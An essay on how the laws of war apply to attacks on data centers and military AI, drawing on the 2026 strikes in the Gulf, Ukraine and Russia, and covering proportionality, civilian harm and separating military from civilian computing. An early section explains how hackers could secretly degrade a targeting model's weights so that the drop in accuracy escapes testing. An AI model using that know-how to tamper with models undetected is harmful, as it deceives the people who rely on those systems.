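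The publisher of an open-weight model can stop offering the file, but it cannot disable a copy on an army's own servers. Moffet and Travers are uneasy about leaving private companies to decide where a war's borders lie. With open weights, the companies lose that power. An enemy that wants to stop the model must target the army's copies or its chips.

### A loss of accuracy that nobody notices

Hackers might instead leave the army's model running but make it slightly worse. If they changed its weights so that it detected 92 percent of the vehicles in drone images, down from 95 percent, it would miss 80 of every 1,000 vehicles instead of 50.

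The army may not notice for a long time. If its engineers test the model on 100 vehicles, they should expect about eight misses instead of five. But an untouched model would miss eight or more about 13 percent of the time by chance, so the result would be weak evidence of sabotage. A test on 10,000 vehicles would produce about 800 misses instead of 500, which chance could not explain, but few units at the front have time to run a test that large.

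In one sense, the sabotaged model is plainly not neutralized, because the army still trusts and uses it. Mines on a runway work by stopping the aircraft, whereas this sabotage works only while the army keeps using the model. But the word "partial" ought to mean something, and an army whose radar has lost some of its range has lost part of what the radar was for. On that reading, a model that misses 30 more vehicles in every thousand is partly neutralized.

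The second reading is more useful, provided the attacker can meet the rest of the test. The attacker would have to expect a definite advantage from those 30 vehicles, and could have good grounds to expect one if it had stolen a copy of the model and measured the effect beforehand. It would also have to consider how the army uses the model's answers. If an analyst checks every image, they may find the missing vehicles and the advantage may disappear.

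The hackers' sabotage changes the enemy's equipment. If weights are an object, that equipment has to be a military objective before anyone may damage it. Some would compare the sabotage to camouflage, which Article 37 of the Protocol permits as a ruse of war, along with decoys and misinformation, but camouflage only changes what the enemy sees.

Under either reading, the sabotage may be more useful to the attacker than deleting the file. An army will load another copy within minutes if it finds its model gone, but it has no reason to replace a damaged model that it still trusts.

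## Civilian harm and the duty to separate military from civilian computing

Hackers may be able to damage an army's model without affecting anyone else, but bombing the data center that runs it will usually stop civilian services as well. Even if the building is a military objective, the attacker must try to reduce civilian harm and must call off the attack if the remaining harm would be excessive. The defender must also protect civilians, which can mean keeping its military computing away from civilian computing.

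### An attack on a shared data center

Suppose an army analyzes drone video in a commercial data center that also runs a city's ambulance dispatch software, a bank's payment system and a video game. An attacker has good evidence of the military work and expects a missile strike to stop the analysis for six hours while the attacker's troops cross a river.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires the attacker to choose, where feasible, weapons and tactics that cause less incidental harm. The attacker could strike at night, when fewer technicians are in the building, or have hackers lock the army out if they could keep it out for the full six hours. The attacker must also give an effective warning if circumstances permit. A day's notice would let the ambulance service move its software elsewhere, but the army could move its software too, so the attacker would have a good reason not to give that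 notice.

The attacker must then estimate the harm it cannot avoid, starting with people near the explosion. Technicians are civilians, and their deaths count unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. O'Grady explains that, under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military or similar harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. An engineer adjusting the army's targeting model might meet all three conditions, but someone repairing the cooling system for every customer does not meet the last one.

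Smoke can harm people outside the building, because batteries, cables and generator fuel give off toxic fumes when they burn. Foreseeable illness among the neighbors counts as injury. Moffet and Travers say most data centers are in less populated industrial areas. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that studies pollution from wars, says they are often in populated areas and that coverage of the 2026 attacks has ignored the pollution. An attacker has to examine the particular site rather than rely on either generalization.

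An attack on a computing center may do the most harm miles away, to people who depend on its services. Suppose an ambulance service that relies on the center handles 400 urgent calls a day, and that working with telephones and paper maps raises each caller's risk of death by one percentage point. A six-hour outage would affect 100 calls and cause about one extra death. But the provider may restore the army's work first. If the ambulance service waits three days, the outage would affect 1,200 calls and cause about 12 extra deaths. In that case, an attacker who counted only the two technicians on the night shift would leave out most of the expected deaths.

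Finally, the attacker compares the harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", though no formula converts one into the other. Blinding the enemy's drones during a river crossing might save hundreds of soldiers, and many commanders would accept 12 expected civilian deaths for that. On a quiet front, the same six hours would bring far less advantage, and the attack would probably be disproportionate. If headquarters postpones the crossing after the commander has approved the strike, the commander has to reconsider the strike.

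### Whether a lost service counts as harm

The rule of proportionality covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The video game's players suffer none of these. In their March analysis of the Gulf strikes for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt write that lawyers agree that mere inconvenience does not count. They say the trouble of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would count only if it eventually had physical consequences, such as severe hunger. They also say it is unsettled whether a system's loss of functionality can count without any physical consequences.

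The argument for leaving such losses out is based on the wording of the rule. A customer who cannot pay a bill has not been injured, and the customer's phone has not been damaged. Including these losses would also require attackers to weigh the harm from millions of failed payments, which they have little means of estimating.

The case for counting lost civilian services in the proportionality assessment depends on what "damage" means. If France's loss-of-service test for cyberattacks also applied to proportionality, every cash machine that stopped working after a strike on the bank's servers would be a damaged civilian object. The cash machines are outside the data center, so even the United States and Israel, which do not count civilian servers inside a targeted building, could not exclude them as part of the military objective. France has not said that its view extends this far, but it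 would be awkward for a state to treat a disabled machine as damaged only when a cyberattack disabled it.

Counting a lost service would not make every attack on a data center unlawful. An hour without card payments would weigh almost nothing, while a month without wages for a city's workers might weigh a great deal. The narrower view often leads to a similar result for the long outage, because people without money eventually go hungry or stop buying medicine. The two views differ most over serious financial losses that never make anyone ill, such as the collapse of a small business. Permanently lost files raise the separate question of whether data is an object.

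### What the 2026 strikes did to civilians

CEOBS cites a conservative estimate of at least 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026. Most of the documented effects in the Gulf were commercial, including disruptions at the business software company Snowflake and at the banks, payment companies and ride-hailing platform already mentioned.

In Kyiv, people mainly lost their internet connections. Antoniuk reports that one provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network in the September 23 attack, and that another had outages as far away as the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions. CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv* reports that court services were also disrupted. The power failures that AWS and the Kyiv provider Utels reported were at the data centers, not in people's homes.

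President Zelensky said that Russia hit a data center in Kyiv twice on the morning of September 27, injuring three people, two of them children (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children*, 2026). Two days earlier, when Russia struck Datagroup, an attack on the city's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven (TechSpot, *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Datagroup strike caused those casualties.

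The strikes on Yandex affected the widest range of services, because more than 50,000 businesses use its cloud. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) describes taxi drivers who could not reach their passengers and commercial courts that reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Two federal systems, for veterinary oversight and for tracking pesticides, went into emergency mode. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that some customers lost access to all their money in Yandex Pay, and that one wrote "I have no money for food". The payment service was partly working again by October 13, according to Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026). The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) describes the outages as mostly temporary inconveniences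 for many Russians.

People with diabetes faced a more serious risk. Some wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar continuously and sends the readings to a phone, with an alarm if the level becomes dangerous. Very low blood sugar can cause a coma or death. The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026) found that several such services had failed because they depended on Yandex. Parents could no longer check a child's readings from a distance. Some automated insulin delivery systems also need these readings. Patients could still prick a finger and use an ordinary meter, as the sensor maker Sinocare advised. The article describes no deaths or injuries.

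The effects also reached other countries. Taxi and food-delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, with similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. DIESL estimates that in 2025 about 11 percent of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan and 7 percent in Kazakhstan used Yandex for email, so some officials there may have lost messages and files. The rule of proportionality protects civilians in all countries, including those not involved in the war.

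Attackers have to consider only the effects they could foresee. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that the sites were military objectives.

| Effect | Does it count in proportionality? | Could the attacker have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf banking and payment apps failed | Disputed, unless physical harm followed | Yes, at least in general |
| Strikes injured people in Kyiv | Yes | Yes, in a large city |
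| Kyiv households lost internet access | Yes, if missing a missile warning was likely to get people hurt; otherwise disputed | Yes, since Russia chose some sites for their internet traffic |
| Yandex Pay customers lost access to money | Disputed, unless people were likely to go hungry | Yes, since Yandex runs the service |
| Glucose monitoring failed | Yes, to the extent that patients were likely to come to harm | The general risk yes, the particular apps only with research |
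| Taxi apps failed abroad | No, if the result was only inconvenience | Yes, since Yandex operates there |

The case of the glucose monitors shows how much an attacker could learn beforehand. Russia's digital ministry had put Sinocare's sensors on a list of essential services and said that all the monitoring systems on the list processed their data only inside Russia. An attacker could learn the country from that statement, but not the building. There was better evidence after the first strike, because the monitoring service Nightscout.online had been down since October 8. Ukraine therefore had more reason to expect medical outages when its drones hit Vladimir on the night of October 10–11.

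Repeated strikes also do more harm than the first one suggests, because cloud companies generally build their systems to survive a single failure. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers but was unprepared to lose three in four days, according to the Associated Press. An attacker planning a series of strikes can be expected to know how these systems are built, and cannot assume that the third strike will cause as little disruption as the first.

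### The defender's duty

Under Article 58 of the Protocol, each side must take precautions to protect civilians "under their control" from enemy attacks. To the maximum extent feasible, it must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other necessary precautions. McKenzie and Massingham (2021) apply this duty to digital infrastructure in *Taking Care Against the Computer*, and argue in a separate text that the infrastructure's designers must consider it too. The ICRC's study lists a similar duty as customary law, which would bind Iran, Israel and the United States.

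The Tallinn Manual 2.0 says states should separate, compartmentalize or otherwise shield civilian data and systems. UNIDIR leaves open whether this requires strict physical separation. Software that keeps customers apart on a shared server can stop one from reading another's files, but it cannot protect those files if a missile hits the server.

The words "under their control" in Article 58 leave a gap when an army rents computing abroad. Suppose American forces had been using Amazon's data centers in Dubai, though no public evidence shows this. The bank customers there lived under the control of the Emirates, not the United States, so the Emirates would have owed them the duty but might not have known what the Americans were running. The United States would have created the danger but could argue that it owed these customers nothing under the article. UNIDIR wants governments and companies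 to clarify who is responsible for what.

Timing is another difficulty. Article 58 addresses parties to a conflict, but a government that first considers separation when war breaks out will find its data centers already built and its software installed. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face later.

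Ukraine took a precaution of this kind in 2022 when it moved state data abroad, and the Associated Press credits the move with limiting the damage from Russian strikes. Russia, by contrast, requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country. Western sanctions have also made foreign services hard to use, so a few domestic companies now run many of the services people depend on. Article 58 does not forbid a state to keep data at home, but Russia could have required essential services to keep working copies with more than one domestic provider. After the strikes, Yandex moved some of its work to three rival clouds, which suggests that this was at least partly feasible.

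Under Article 51(8), the attacker stays bound by proportionality and precautions even if the defender has recklessly mixed its targeting software with hospital records.

### How armies could separate their computing

The strictest measure Klonowska and Schmitt discuss in their March article is to keep military work out of any data center that serves civilians. They observe that North Korean attacks on South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center, which was set up for sensitive military documents and plans, did not affect civilian services. Those attacks were network intrusions, so they provide little evidence about the effects of bombing. But a military-only center would at least have no civilian servers, such as a bank's, for a missile to destroy.

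The main objection to separating military from civilian computing is that armed forces need the capacity of commercial clouds. Israel argues that these clouds give it advanced chips and storage that it could not get from state-owned centers alone, and UNIDIR describes commercial providers as the only ones currently able to handle the volume of data that modern armed forces produce. But an army can rent from a commercial provider without sharing a building with civilians, as the United States does in Microsoft's two reserved regions, so the objection is stronger against state ownership than against separation.

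Separating military from civilian computing is expensive. Suppose an army needs 20 units of computing on an average day and 100 during an offensive. If it has its own center, it must pay for all 100 units and leave 80 idle on an average day. In a shared cloud, civilians could use those 80 units between offensives. A rich country may be able to afford the idle chips, but a small one may not, and the duty to separate extends only to what is feasible. In judging feasibility, a state may consider the success of its military operations. Sharing a cloud is therefore easier to defend on that ground if the army could not otherwise run its air defenses than if sharing only saves some money.

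Putting military work in separate modules, such as the portable data centers that Amazon makes for the US Defense Department, costs less. The army can buy only the units it needs and place them on a base. They provide far less computing than a large cloud region, and each needs its own cooling, power and guards. Placing one in the parking lot of a civilian data center would remove much of the benefit of separation, because a strike on the module could also damage the center. A nearby strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain site, and a fire can spread from a module to the hall beside it.

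Even this may not be feasible when an army buys the same commercial service as everyone else. O'Grady suggests that companies could at least label military work in their own systems. A label would help a provider decide where to run the work, but an attacker cannot see it and it does not limit the damage from a bomb.

If separation is impossible, the army can still choose which civilian customers it shares a building with. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest keeping military data and AI out of data centers that handle critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. In the river-crossing example, moving the ambulance software to another building would prevent most of the expected deaths, even if the video game stayed. This is probably the most cost-effective of the three measures because it requires no new buildings. The provider would have to know which customers are critical and stop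 its software from moving military work into their buildings, which leaves fewer places to restart that work after a failure. The technicians and the remaining customers would still be in danger.

All these measures make the army's own computing easier to attack lawfully. A data center that serves only the army is not covered by the presumption of civilian status, and an attack on it may cause little civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. An army that follows Article 58 therefore gives up some of the protection it would get from sharing data centers with banks and hospitals. The rule exists partly because an army has little incentive to separate its work voluntarily.

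### Proposals to protect data centers

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets under IHL (Kayyali, 2026, *Dual-use and dual damage*). It also wants governments and operators to clearly separate military from civilian uses. SMEX is concerned that hospitals, schools and payment systems increasingly depend on data centers, so a strike on one can harm people throughout a society.

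The strongest objection to a complete ban on attacking data centers is that it would give armies a safe place from which to direct attacks. An army that ran its targeting software in a data center could keep bombing its enemy, and the enemy could not lawfully bomb the data center. SMEX's director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centers to the electric grid, but particular power stations can be military objectives under IHL. SMEX also calls for precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets", which implies that military use can make them lawful targets. Its demand for a firewall fits existing law much better than its demand for immunity.

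States could instead give special protection to a limited number of sites. A 1999 treaty on cultural property is a possible model. It lets a state obtain enhanced protection for a site of the greatest importance to humanity if, among other conditions, the state declares that it will not use the site for military purposes. A similar treaty for computing could list the data centers that run emergency calls, hospital records and basic payments. UN groups have produced norms against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure, but those norms are not binding and do not cover bombing.

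The declaration would be harder to verify than one about a museum, because an enemy can often see whether soldiers have occupied a building but cannot see whether an army has rented a virtual machine. The enemy would have to trust the declaration or ask for inspections, and few governments would allow inspectors near servers full of medical and financial records. If the declaration is true, the data center is also already a civilian object, so attacking it is already unlawful. The treaty's main benefits would be to identify the most important sites for attackers and to commit the defender to keeping its army out of them.

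The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a computer-readable counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof. It would attach a cryptographically secured marker to the systems of hospitals, certain humanitarian organizations and other protected bodies, so that an intruder's software could recognize them. According to O'Grady, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group on the emblem in July 2025, and a prototype deployment followed in July 2026. The emblem would make existing protection visible without adding to it, and a hacker who ignored it could hardly claim to have mistaken a hospital's systems for military ones.

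O'Grady doubts that the emblem would solve the problem of shared infrastructure. If a hospital's database and an army's planning software are in the same building, a hacker who sees the emblem can avoid the database, but the building can still be a military objective. The emblem could still affect proportionality, because an attacker who knows that a marked system is inside cannot claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable. In a bombing, this depends on whether the attacker can connect the emblem to a particular building, which is often difficult in a commercial cloud.
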